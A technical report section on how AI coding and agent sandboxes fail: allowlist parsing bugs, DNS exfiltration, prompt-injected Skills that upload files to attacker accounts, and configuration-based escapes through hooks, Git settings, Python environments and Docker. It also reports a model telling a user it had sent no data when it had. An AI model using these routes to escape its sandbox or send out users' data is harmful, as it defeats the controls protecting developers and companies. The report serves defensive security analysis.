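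*CVE-2025-66479* (INCIBE, 2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as a protection mechanism failure and rates its severity 1.8 out of 10, which is low. An attacker still needed hostile code or instructions at work inside the sandbox to exploit the flaw, which may partly explain the score. But the sandbox exists to contain such code, and users who had chosen an empty list lost the entire network boundary, so 1.8 seems too low for them.

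A filter can also let traffic through because of a setting, without any bug. If a user turns off Claude Code's permission checks, sandboxed commands may connect to hosts outside the allowlist unless a separate strict setting or an administrator's lock is on. Anthropic documents this behavior, which is consistent with the user having asked for no interruptions. But a user who wrote an allowlist might expect it to apply in every mode.

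The problem extends beyond Anthropic's products. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* tested four open-source agents, including the popular OpenClaw, and found that running them securely required detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. An allowlist is a small part of that configuration, but users may not notice when it allows too much, because everything still runs normally, whereas a list that is too narrow breaks their work.

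### One hostname, two readings

Security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed a different flaw in Claude Code's filter in May 2026. This time the proxy was running and the allowlist had entries, but two pieces of software interpreted the same hostname differently.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* gives Guan's example of a policy that allows only subdomains of Google's main domain. A hostname could satisfy this policy and still lead to an attacker's server if it contained a null byte, a character that some software treats as the end of text. The allowlist check read the whole name and approved it because it ended in the permitted domain. The operating system's lookup software read only the part before the null byte, which belonged to the attacker, so the proxy connected to the attacker's server.

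Each reading follows a common programming convention, and either would have been harmless if both components had used it. The fix was to validate names before matching them against the allowlist. Valid hostnames do not contain null bytes, so the proxy can reject any name that contains one without blocking legitimate traffic.

The flaw was in the SOCKS proxy and affected Claude Code from the sandbox's release on 20 October 2025 until the end of March 2026 or shortly afterwards (Anthropic and Guan disagree on which version was the first safe one). Guan's example depends on a wildcard entry. An allowlist of exact hostnames was probably safe from this mismatch, because the check would have compared the whole name, not just its ending. For the first five weeks Claude Code had both flaws, so the sandbox gave full network access to users who wanted none, and hostile code could get around the filter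 if a user had allowed a domain by wildcard.

Ordinary tools don't send malformed hostnames, so the flaw mattered only if an attacker could influence what code ran in the sandbox. Guan pointed out that an attacker could do this through prompt injection, and that the code could then send out credentials, access tokens and details of a company's systems.

Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages had a related error. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that the tool decided whether to trust an address by checking how it began. A hostname can begin with the name of a trusted site and still belong to somebody else, because ownership depends on how the name ends. Claude Code could therefore send requests to an attacker's domain automatically. The tool runs outside the command sandbox, so the sandbox could not have stopped these requests.

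That flaw has a severity score of 7.1, which counts as high. It scored much higher than the loss of all network restrictions on sandboxed commands, even though it was an error in just one tool's list of trusted sites. The scores seem a poor guide to how much of an assistant's egress control a flaw removes.

Both errors came from treating a hostname as ordinary text and comparing only part of it. Hostnames follow rules about which characters may appear and which part identifies the owner. Software that first splits the name into its parts and rejects anything that breaks these rules is less likely to make either mistake.

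### Name lookups as an unfiltered channel

A filter can handle every connection correctly and still miss data that leaves through the DNS lookup beforehand. When a program looks up a name, the query passes through DNS servers until it reaches one that answers for the domain. The domain's owner can run that server and record the names queried. A program can therefore send data to the owner by putting it in the name, without ever opening a connection to the owner's server.

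Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes this gap in the cloud container where ChatGPT runs Python code. The finding does not concern code on a user's own computer. OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections from the container, but DNS lookups still worked. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem when Check Point reported it, and had fully deployed a fix before the paper was published in March 2026.

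Check Point demonstrated the leak with a custom version of ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, described symptoms and asked for an interpretation. The researchers' server received the name and the medical assessment. The user saw no warning or request for approval. When asked, ChatGPT said it had not sent the data anywhere.

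According to Check Point Research, ChatGPT gave no warning because the model operated as if its container could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as an external transfer. The model's safeguards might have provided a second defence, but they depended on the container's isolation being complete. An attacker could also choose what to steal, such as the model's short assessment of a long document, which may be more useful than the document itself and is easier to send through a narrow channel.

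The channel worked in both directions because DNS replies can also carry data. The researchers used it to run commands inside the container and receive the results without anything appearing in the conversation. The commands did not pass through the model, so its safety checks did not apply. This was an egress bypass rather than a sandbox escape, because the code never left its container.

The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found the same gap in a code interpreter that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers to developers of AI agents. AWS had advertised the interpreter's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", but the mode still allowed public DNS queries. BeyondTrust later updated its article to say that AWS had closed this route. Two large companies with strong security teams had failed to block DNS queries, perhaps because engineers tend to think of DNS as a basic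 part of a computer rather than as internet access.

Claude Code's local sandbox avoids this problem. A sandboxed command normally can't look up outside names itself, and Anthropic lists failed lookups among the symptoms users will see when a tool ignores the proxy. The proxy looks up a name only after it has passed the allowlist. If the proxy looked up every name before checking it, it could deliver data to an attacker even if it then refused the connection. With a wildcard entry, a command can still cause lookups for names it chooses within the permitted domain, but these go to that domain's name servers, not to an arbitrary attacker.

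### How misleading the proxy defeats the sandbox

The proxy needs network access that the sandboxed command lacks, so it runs on the host, outside the sandbox, with the same network access as the user's other programs. Code that misleads the proxy can use this access without leaving the sandbox. Security engineers call such a proxy a confused deputy because it uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party.

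In the hostname flaw, the operating system correctly enforced Claude Code's restrictions, and the command connected only to the proxy. The proxy, which is part of Claude Code's own software, then made the forbidden connection. A firewall that filters traffic by the program sending it would probably have allowed this, since the proxy makes outside connections all the time. Stronger isolation, such as a virtual machine, would not have helped if it used the same proxy, because the code inside could have exploited the proxy in the same way.

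The open DNS channel in ChatGPT's container worked similarly. The container could not contact the researchers' server directly, but the DNS servers it was allowed to use could forward its queries there. In the empty-allowlist flaw, the sandbox left the command's own network connection in place, so no one had to get traffic past a proxy.

An attacker who tricks the proxy gains network access but no additional access to files. This is often enough to steal data from a developer's computer, because sandboxed commands can read most of the disk by default. A user who blocks reads of saved credentials, or keeps them off the machine, loses much less when the filter fails.

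Anthropic says its own proxy was the part that failed, and cites the leak that PromptArmor demonstrated in Cowork. In that case the proxy followed its rule, but the rule was too broad. The two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox are better evidence that Anthropic's own components are the weak ones, because the code itself was wrong. Many attackers and researchers have tested the kernel features and hypervisors for many years, while the proxies are much newer and have to interpret input that may come from hostile code.

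Anthropic has since let Claude Code users mask a credential, so that sandboxed commands see only a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value into requests to approved hosts. A stolen placeholder is useless. But the proxy must decrypt traffic to insert the real value, and it relies on a destination check to decide which servers receive it. An error in that check could cause the proxy to send the secret to the wrong server. Masking is still probably safer than leaving the credential readable, especially if the user limits it to one or two named hosts. By default, the proxy can insert a masked credential into requests to every host on the allowlist, so users with long allowlists benefit most from setting that limit.

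### Building a sound filter

A sound filter refuses any traffic that no rule allows, including DNS lookups, protocols that the proxy doesn't handle, and all traffic when the allowlist is empty. Claude Code asks the user about unlisted hosts, which is weaker than refusing them because people readily approve prompts. Its strict setting refuses unlisted hosts without asking.

The filter should also first convert each hostname to one standard form and reject any name it can't convert. People can write the same hostname with different capitals or a final dot, and software may treat these as different names. The allowlist check and the lookup should both use the converted name, because if the lookup uses the original text, the two components may still parse it differently.

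The proxy should be the only component that looks up names for sandboxed code. It should look up a name only after the name passes the allowlist check, then check the returned address and connect to that address without a second lookup. If a company's own proxy does the lookup instead, that proxy also has to check the address, because no other component will.

The filter should fail closed, meaning that it refuses traffic when it meets an error or an ambiguity. Claude Code does this for some allowlist entries that contain IPv6 addresses, the newer form of internet address. Colons separate the parts of an IPv6 address, but a colon can also introduce a port number, so some entries have two possible meanings. Claude Code either reads an ambiguous allowlist entry in a way that permits no more than the user wrote or drops the entry. If the entry is in a list of forbidden hosts, Claude Code blocks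 every possible reading.

The exception is that Claude Code ignores any entry in the list of forbidden hosts that it can't interpret at all. A typo can then leave open a destination that an administrator meant to block, though Claude Code's diagnostic command warns about unreliable spellings. The same typo in an allowlist would more likely block a legitimate site, and somebody would notice. Administrators are therefore better off allowing only the few hosts that people need than allowing a broad range and trying to forbid the dangerous parts.

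## Data leaving through approved destinations

Even a short allowlist may include a service where anyone can open an account. A sandboxed command can send files to an attacker's account on that service without breaking any network rule. Claude Cowork had this weakness when Anthropic released it in January 2026.

### The file upload from Cowork

PromptArmor demonstrated the theft with a folder of confidential property documents. The victim had connected the folder to Cowork and added a document found online that looked like a Skill, a set of instructions Claude follows for a particular kind of task. The document contained hidden instructions for Claude to upload a file to Anthropic's own storage service with the attacker's API key, which identifies the account making a request. When the victim asked for an analysis of the folder, Cowork uploaded a loan estimate with financial figures and partial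 Social Security numbers, without asking for approval. The attacker could then open the file from their own account and ask Claude questions about it.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. Claude Opus 4.5 resists injected instructions better, but in a test with a different document it also sent customer records to an attacker's account.

The weakness was older than Cowork. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in Claude's chat service. *Claude Pirate*, his October 2025 post on Embrace The Red, describes using it to steal a user's earlier conversation. Claude often refused his hidden instructions until he changed them, apparently because a visible API key looked suspicious. Anthropic later wrote that the model could not have helped in the Cowork case because there was nothing unusual for it to detect. Rehberger's experience suggests that Claude sometimes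 did notice something unusual, but that an attacker could keep rewriting the instructions until they no longer looked suspicious.

### Why the filter let the upload through

Cowork needs Anthropic's API, which programs use to send requests to Claude, so the API's domain was on the allowlist. The user's account and the attacker's account both use that domain. Only the API key distinguished the theft from a legitimate upload, and the key is in the encrypted part of the request. The proxy checked only the hostname, so it let the upload through. Decrypting the request would not have been enough, because the allowlist had no rule about whose keys to accept.

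Anthropic's servers were in no better position to stop the upload, because they received a valid key and an ordinary file, as they would from any customer's own program.

Anthropic says it used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes an entry as a "capability grant", because an attacker may be able to use every function an allowed domain offers. Anthropic had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account when it allowed its API's domain. Administrators therefore have to consider what a stranger with an account could do on a site, as well as whether they trust its owner.

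The same problem arises wherever many customers share a domain. Anthropic's *Web tools*, a guide for companies that run Claude Desktop with another provider's model service, warns that commands can reach a shared host "with any account's credentials" and so send data to an outside account. An entry can also open a domain to more parts of the assistant than the administrator intended. An administrator may add a host so that a web page previewed in the desktop application's Code sessions can load its fonts, but this also lets Claude's commands contact the host.

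### The repair and its place in the virtual machine

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that decrypts requests to its API and accepts only those with the token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it rejects an attacker's key. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix, a sandbox that can communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The proxy also blocks certain headers, the labelled fields that accompany a web request, because they could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sender. Code in the sandbox might otherwise have used those servers to contact an address that the allowlist forbids.

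The repair covers only traffic to Anthropic's API. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, a study based on reverse engineering, found that the proxy decrypts only this traffic. Connections to GitHub and to the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages stay encrypted, so Cowork can check only their hostnames. Rehberger had warned that other domains on the default list might allow similar theft.

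Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. That rules out running the check on the servers, but not on the host. A proxy on the host could also identify requests from the virtual machine, and code in the guest could not alter the proxy.

Pluto Security describes the proxy as running on the host, but its evidence fits Anthropic's description better, because the proxy's certificate carries the name of the main service program inside the guest. That program runs as root, the account with full control of a Linux system. Ordinary session code runs under a separate account with fewer rights, so it should not be able to interfere with the proxy.

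Like Cowork's other controls inside the guest, the proxy would probably not stop an intruder who gained root there. The hostname filter, which Pluto Security also locates on the host, would still allow traffic to Anthropic's API, so uploads to an attacker's account would work again without the intruder having to break through the hypervisor. Root access is a realistic concern, since Accomplish AI gained it in the guest on Macs through a flaw in the Linux kernel, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that researchers at Armadin set out to run code as root in Cowork's Windows virtual machine with no egress limits.

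Cloud sessions enforce destination limits more strongly because all their traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which code inside can't reconfigure or avoid. Anthropic says this proxy filters destinations but does not say whether it checks accounts.

Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can add an account check outside the user's computer. The company's network proxy decrypts each request bound for Anthropic and adds a header naming the company's organisation. Anthropic then refuses accounts from any other organisation. Pluto Security considers this essential for Enterprise customers, mainly because it stops employees from switching to personal accounts. It should also stop uploads that use an attacker's key, even from a guest the attacker controls, as long as the traffic has to pass through the company's proxy.

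### What three allowed domains permit

Suppose a developer allows an assistant to reach three domains for a project: the npm registry to install JavaScript packages, GitHub to download code, and one of the company's Amazon storage buckets (named containers for files in cloud storage) to fetch test data. The developer wants only downloads, but all three services also accept uploads.

| Allowed domain | Intended use | What else a sender can do | Can it store data under another person's account? |
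|---|---|---|---|
| The npm registry | Install packages | Publish a package containing the data | Yes |
| GitHub | Download code | Upload the data to a public project or text snippet | Yes |
| One company bucket, named in the hostname | Fetch test data | Write to that bucket, if its permissions allow | No |

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) explains the risk of the first two entries, npm and GitHub. Anyone can open a free npm account and publish a package, so injected instructions can direct the assistant to put private data in a package that the attacker can read. GitHub also accepts uploads, and an attacker can use it to give the assistant further instructions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that allowing GitHub can create paths for exfiltration.

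The third entry is safer because its hostname identifies a single bucket that belongs to the company. An attacker could receive data through it only if the bucket let outsiders read its files. The developer would lose this protection by using a wildcard to allow every Amazon cloud address, since any Amazon customer can create a bucket whose address matches. Amazon also accepts requests to a shared hostname, with the bucket's name later in the address. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't see that part, so allowing the shared hostname allows every customer's bucket.

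Claude Science is an Anthropic application that runs analysis code for researchers. According to Anthropic's *Network requirements*, its sandbox always blocks the shared hostnames of several storage services, including Amazon's and Google's, but users can allow an individual bucket whose name is part of the hostname. The sandbox also blocks a fixed list of anonymous upload sites, text-sharing sites and services that accept posted data without an account, and neither users nor administrators can remove entries from this list.

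These rules still leave the first two entries in the example open. Claude Science allows GitHub and npm by default. Individual users can't turn them off, but an organisation that manages the list can. Claude Science therefore blocks uploads to sites that require no account but allows them to sites where an attacker can open a free account. An organisation can replace the public Python package registry with an internal copy, so it doesn't need to allow the public one.

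Blocking uploads while allowing downloads would help with some sites, but the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic to tell them apart. Even then, a request that looks like a download can carry data in the address. PromptArmor gives the example of Google's document domain, which also hosts online forms. A link can contain the answers to a form, so an assistant that opens the link may send data to the form's owner.

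### A service that made requests for the sandbox

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a different flaw, in a service that could contact the internet on the sandbox's behalf. Copilot Cowork uses Anthropic's models but is a separate product from Claude Cowork. Users can open it from a browser or a desktop application, but it runs in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) promotes this as a security advantage because files are not stored locally. Microsoft's *Application card* says it can't access files on the user's device, although users can upload them. The flaw therefore threatened a company's cloud data more than the files on an employee's laptop.

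Microsoft intended Copilot Cowork's sandbox to block network access. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a service outside the sandbox that copied files between the sandbox and Microsoft's storage. Code in the sandbox could give this service any web address to copy a file from, including one on an attacker's server, and the service had the internet access to reach it. The code could send data out in the address, and the file that came back could contain new commands for code in the sandbox to run.

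PromptArmor demonstrated this with a Skill that a user might find online. One of its scripts did compare two documents, but it also gave the attacker control of the sandbox. The attacker could then use the agent's own connections to read emails, SharePoint files and chat history. Pressing the stop button did not end the attack, because background processes kept running after the agent stopped. Microsoft says it does not validate custom Skills.

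Despite the article's title, this was an egress bypass, not a sandbox escape, because the attacker's code stayed inside the sandbox. It differed from the Claude Cowork upload because Microsoft's policy did not permit the final destination. The file-copying service worked as designed, but Microsoft had let untrusted code choose the address. Microsoft could remove that choice by blocking the service's access to the internet or by having it accept only references to files in the user's storage.

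PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, eight days after Microsoft made the product generally available. A month later, Microsoft asked for more information and said it was developing a fix. On 19 August it confirmed that it had mitigated the problem, but PromptArmor's account does not explain how.

### Web search, connectors and browser control

Cowork's network settings do not apply to web search, web fetching, MCP connections or Claude's control of the Chrome browser, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*.

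A search query can contain private data, but it goes to a search provider rather than a server the attacker chooses, so search alone is a poor way to deliver stolen files. Fetching a page is more dangerous because the attacker may own the server and can read the address the assistant requests. Anthropic limits Cowork's web fetching to search results and addresses the user has shared, which should stop the model from adding private data to an address. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, praised this design in Claude's chat service but reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it.

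The rule for web fetching depends on the edition of Claude Desktop. When a company uses another provider's model service, Cowork fetches pages from the user's device and checks each address, including any redirect, against the allowlist. If the company has its own MCP server fetch the pages, the allowlist does not apply. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* describes a similar check in the edition for US government agencies, where web search and connectors are exempt. These differences may explain some of the conflicting statements in Anthropic's guidance on web access.

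Plugins can also create exceptions to the administrator's allowlist in deployments that use another provider's models. If a plugin adds a command-line tool to Cowork's sandbox, the tool can reach the hosts that the plugin declares, even if the allowlist is empty. An administrator who approves such a plugin also approves those hosts.

Connectors link the assistant to services such as email and Slack. In a local session, the desktop application can contact these services directly. In a cloud session, Anthropic's servers contact them. Neither route goes through the sandbox's network filter. The login tokens stay outside a cloud sandbox, but the assistant can still use the connector to send a message or create a file.

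The main control on connectors is therefore approval. On Team and Enterprise plans, Cowork by default asks for approval in each task before it uses a connector tool that can make changes. It also asks about any tool its connector has not labelled as read-only, which includes most tools on custom connectors. This cautious approach produces more prompts.

Attackers can also exploit an exception to an approval rule. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an earlier finding, separate from the flaw in the file-copying service. Copilot Cowork needed no approval to send an email or Teams message to its own user. Such a message could load images from an outside server, so opening it could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files. The attack worked in all five trials. PromptArmor attributed the problem to how the products fit together rather than to a specific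 bug, since each function was harmless by itself.

Browser control bypasses the sandbox's network filter because the traffic comes from the user's computer, not from Cowork's virtual machine. This is true whether Claude uses the browser built into the desktop application or the user's own Chrome. In Chrome, Claude also has the user's cookies and logged-in accounts, so it may be able to post data to a site that sandboxed commands can't reach. Copilot Cowork has a preview feature that also browses from the user's computer, using Microsoft Edge under the company's existing browser policies.

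Anthropic runs safety checks on each browser action and blocks some high-risk sites. During Cowork's research preview, Pluto Security found that the default blocklist covered banking and cryptocurrency sites but not cloud administration consoles, password managers or payroll systems. It recommended that companies turn off Chrome control unless they had a specific need for it, and that those leaving it on allow only the sites the work required. Administrators can turn off web search, Chrome control and the built-in browser separately.

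## Escapes through files and services that host programs trust

A sandboxed command has to be able to write to the project folder, or the assistant would be of little use. But the developer's editor, Git and other programs on the host read the same files, and the sandbox's designers may not have considered all of these programs. Some of them run commands they find in the files. This was the most common route out of a sandbox in the reports that security researchers published in 2026.

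### From a permitted write to a command on the host

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to get a project's tests working, and one of the files it reads contains hidden instructions. The code the assistant then runs can't write to the developer's home folder or connect to an unlisted server, but it can change the project. A typical project contains files that control other programs. These may set which commands the editor runs when the project opens, or which scripts Git runs after a change. If the sandboxed code writes a command into one of these files, the command runs the next time the editor or Git reads the file.

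That command starts outside the sandbox, so it runs with all the developer's rights. It can read saved credentials and use the computer's ordinary network connection, which doesn't go through the assistant's proxy, so the allowlist doesn't restrict it.

This is hard to notice because writing files is the assistant's job, and a program the developer trusts may run the harmful command long after the session. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, point out that project files have for years contained instructions for building, testing and launching software. The programs that read these files assume that a person wrote them and that they went through the usual review, an assumption that no longer holds when a coding assistant writes them.

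### Pillar Security's seven findings

Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which published seven findings about Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity in July 2026. Pillar sells software that monitors how programs on a developer's computer use files written by agents, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that sandboxes alone are not enough. But Cursor and OpenAI fixed flaws that Pillar reported, and official vulnerability records confirm several of those flaws.

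The researchers sort the findings into four failure modes: sandboxes that allow actions by default, project configuration that acts as code, commands judged safe by their names, and privileged services running on the same computer.

| Finding | Product | Failure mode | Kind of repair | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the Mac sandbox's rules | Antigravity | Sandbox allows by default | Deny by default (recommended) | No fix reported |
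| Editor settings the agent could write | Antigravity | Configuration acts as code | Stop the editor from running them automatically (recommended) | No fix reported |
| Hooks in Claude Code's format | Cursor | Configuration acts as code | Ask before running a hook, or sandbox it (recommended) | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Python environments | Cursor | Configuration acts as code | Limit automatic discovery or protect the files (recommended) | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
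| Git data in an unusual place | Cursor | Configuration acts as code | Protect Git data wherever it is and make automatic scans safer (recommended) | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Git command with unsafe options | Codex | Command judged safe by name | Check the options as well as the name (adopted) | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Access to Docker | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Privileged local service | Restrict access to the service (adopted in Cursor) | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0; no fix in Gemini CLI; OpenAI says Codex denies access by default |

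Most of the repairs in the table are Pillar's recommendations, because Cursor's notices list the version that fixed each flaw but don't describe the fix. Pillar's overview marks the Docker finding as fixed without distinguishing between the three products, but its detailed account mentions a shipped fix only for Cursor. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity.

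### Sandboxes that allow by default

A Seatbelt profile can deny everything by default and allow what a program needs, or allow everything by default and deny what seems dangerous. *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (Lisichkin, 2026) examined a build of Antigravity whose profile took the second approach. The profile's list of prohibitions was incomplete, and code could use the gaps to run outside the sandbox.

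A list of prohibitions is complete only if its author has thought of every risky feature in the operating system, including those that are risky only in combination. A profile that denies by default avoids this problem but is harder to write. Lisichkin warns that a developer may spend a week investigating freezes caused by one missing permission. The developer will notice those freezes, but a missing prohibition causes no trouble until somebody exploits it.

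The finding applied to users who had turned off Secure Mode (which is on by default), turned on the terminal sandbox, and let commands run without approval. These users depended most on the sandbox because they had given up the other checks, believing it would protect them.

This finding doesn't establish Lisichkin's broader conclusion that isolation which shares the host's kernel is the wrong design for coding agents. The weakness was in the rules, and Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI closed this route with deny-by-default profiles in the same Seatbelt system. A virtual machine would not have prevented most of the other escapes Pillar found if it wrote to a folder that programs on the host also read.

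### Project configuration that acts as code

Four of the seven findings involved project files that a program outside the sandbox treated as instructions. Three were in Cursor.

Cursor accepts hooks written in Claude Code's format. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that the sandboxed agent could write such a hook into the project, and that Cursor would run it on the host when the agent finished its turn, without asking the user for approval. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10 for severity.

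Cohen suspects that developers tend to secure their own product's settings folder but assume that supporting another product's format is harmless. Cursor now protects Claude Code's settings too. The finding also means that a sandbox must protect files that other products read, because the user may also open the project in another company's editor.

The second Cursor flaw involved Python virtual environments, folders that hold a project's own copy of the Python program and its libraries. Cursor includes a Microsoft extension that searches a project for these environments and runs the Python program in each one to learn its version. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, reports that the extension ran the program outside the sandbox, even though the sandboxed agent could replace that program beforehand.

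The extension recognises an environment by the files inside it, so forbidding the agent to write to folders with the usual names would not have solved the problem. Lisichkin confirmed this with folders whose names had nothing to do with Python. The better options are to turn off the automatic search or to stop sandboxed code from creating or changing the files that make up an environment. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.1.2, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

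Cursor's protection of Git was also weak because it relied on names. A project's Git settings can specify programs for Git to run, so Cursor's Mac sandbox blocked writes to the settings file in its usual location, the .git folder. But Git lets a project keep its data in a folder with another name. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, found that the agent could create such a project, with settings that the rule didn't cover. Cursor's own Git integration then detected the project, automatically checked its status and ran the program specified in the settings.

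This was at least the second time that year that Cursor had to protect Git's settings from its own agent. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records an earlier escape, fixed in Cursor 2.5, in which the agent could write to Git settings and hooks. Cohen argues that the sandbox should protect whatever Git treats as its settings, wherever they are. The Git integration should also switch off such helper programs when it first examines a project, and preferably ask the user before trusting a project that appeared during an agent's session. Either measure might have stopped the attack, but having both guards against a mistake in one.

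The fourth finding was in Antigravity, whose file tools blocked writes to sensitive settings files on a list, but the list omitted one that the editor would later act on. In *A time bomb in .vscode* (2026), Lisichkin argues that adding the missing entry would leave users exposed to the next omission. A list of permitted paths would be safer but would disrupt ordinary work, and a permitted file might still influence a program on the host. Lisichkin therefore wants the editor to stop automatically running settings that an agent has written.

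### Commands judged safe by name

Codex kept a list of commands presumed harmless, which it ran outside the sandbox without asking the user. The list included several Git commands that normally only display information. Fogel (2026), in *GitPwned*, found that one of them could also write to a file when given certain options. Codex checked only the command's name, not its options, so injected instructions could use the command to change the project's Git settings. A later Git command, possibly run by the developer, would then launch a program the attacker had chosen.

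The list determined whether the other protections applied. In Fogel's demonstration, Codex asked the user first when an unlisted program tried to use the network, but it let the Git command through without asking. OpenAI rated the severity at 8.6 out of 10.

OpenAI's outside reviewers could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the hidden instructions. Fogel replied that a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, and that Codex had nothing to stop the command when it did.

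Codex now inspects a Git command's options and asks for approval if the command may do more than read, according to Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database. Routine commands still run without prompts, but Git has many options, and OpenAI has to judge all of them correctly. Backslash Security notes that Codex 0.128.0, released on 30 April 2026, stopped automatically approving another form of Git command, almost three months after the first fix.

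Fogel lists two alternatives. OpenAI could require approval for every Git command, which would close the gap but add prompts to one of the most common activities in programming. It could also have Git ignore dangerous settings each time Codex runs it. That would block the final stage of this attack, but it would not stop the agent from changing the settings or cover Git commands the developer types in another window.

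Codex's trouble with checking commands does not seem to be isolated. Slides from a talk at the security conference Black Hat (2026) list ten reports of command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run unintended commands, across Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. The reports cover more than trusted command names, and because the presenters were looking for command injection, the count does not show how common it is compared with other failures.

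### Privileged services on the same computer

Some programs, such as Docker Desktop, run continuously in the background and do work for other programs. Docker Desktop, which many developers have on their Macs, has wide access to the host. A sandboxed command that can give it instructions may be able to use that access.

*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) demonstrated a sandbox escape through Docker in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. Their sandboxes limited what a command could write directly, but with network access on, the command could contact Docker, which could then make the user's home folder available for reading and writing. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* confirms this result for Cursor on macOS and adds that an attacker could run commands on the host without another permission prompt.

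Unlike Claude Code's proxy, Docker can give a sandboxed command access to the user's files. A network allowlist offers little protection against this because the command first connects to a service on the same computer.

Cursor treated the finding as a serious flaw and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that Codex should not behave this way but did not consider it a default escape, because its current permission system blocks connections to local services such as Docker unless the active profile allows them. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already explained the risk.

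Blocking Docker is inconvenient for developers whose tests need a database or another service in a container. They can approve each use, but they would be approving a program with far more power than its name suggests. A narrower interface that only starts and stops chosen containers would be safer, though someone would have to build it and make it reject dangerous requests.

### A settings file that did not exist yet

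Three months before Pillar, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber of Cymulate, a company that sells simulated attacks for testing security, described much the same pattern in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*. They call it "configuration-based sandbox escape". Sandboxed code changes files that the assistant itself trusts, and the assistant later processes those files outside the sandbox. The files may hold hooks or determine whether the sandbox is on.

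One example is CVE-2026-25725, a flaw in Claude Code's Linux sandbox. When Claude Code starts, it reads a settings file in the project folder, which can contain hooks (commands that run automatically). The sandbox was supposed to make this file read-only, but it did so only if the file existed when the sandbox started. Most projects don't have one, because Claude Code creates it only when a user saves settings for the project. Sandboxed code could therefore create the file and add hooks, which Claude Code would run on the host at the start of a later session.

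The flaw affected only Linux, probably because of how bubblewrap protects files. Bubblewrap makes a file read-only by mounting it that way inside the sandbox, so the file must already exist. A Seatbelt rule applies to a path, so it can stop a program from creating a file there. A second settings file in the same folder was explicitly protected, so the developers evidently knew that such files were dangerous.

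The empty-allowlist flaw in Claude Code had a similar cause. In both cases, the sandbox worked only when the user had configured something.

OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity, at 7.7. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.2. Kalendarov and colleagues recommend protecting every settings path, whether or not the file exists, by creating an empty placeholder or making the settings folder read-only. Users of older versions could protect themselves in much the same way by creating the file before starting the sandbox.

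Making the folder read-only is more reliable because it also covers files that a future version might add, but the agent then has to leave the sandbox to help a developer write hooks or project settings. A placeholder is less restrictive, but Anthropic has to remember to add one for every new file. Anthropic's whole-process sandbox on Linux still has the underlying problem because it also lists the files to protect only at launch.

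Cymulate reported the same class of flaw in Gemini CLI and Codex, and neither vendor had issued a fix when Cymulate published its report in April 2026. The Gemini CLI case involved a container, which normally isolates files more strictly than Seatbelt or bubblewrap, but this container could write to the user's own settings, so the effects could extend beyond the project. OpenAI disputed the Codex report, saying changes to the settings needed the user's approval. Its documentation now lists Codex's settings folders as read-only, but that alone doesn't show whether the protection covers a folder that doesn't exist yet.

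### Settings that ran before the user agreed

A project may also contain a harmful settings file before the assistant starts. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there, but between mid-2025 and January 2026 Anthropic received three reports of flaws that took effect before the user answered.

In the most direct case, an attacker could put a hook in the settings file of a project that a developer downloaded to review a proposed change. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the hook ran before the developer could decline. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed something from the folder too early.

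Like CVE-2026-25725, these attacks worked because a host program treated a project file as the user's own instructions. They were not escapes in the same sense, because they did not need sandboxed code to write anything. Anthropic fixed each one by making the program wait for the user to accept the trust prompt before reading and acting on the project's settings. It now advises other developers to be as cautious as they would be with a request from the internet when their software opens a project, loads its settings or listens for connections from the same computer.

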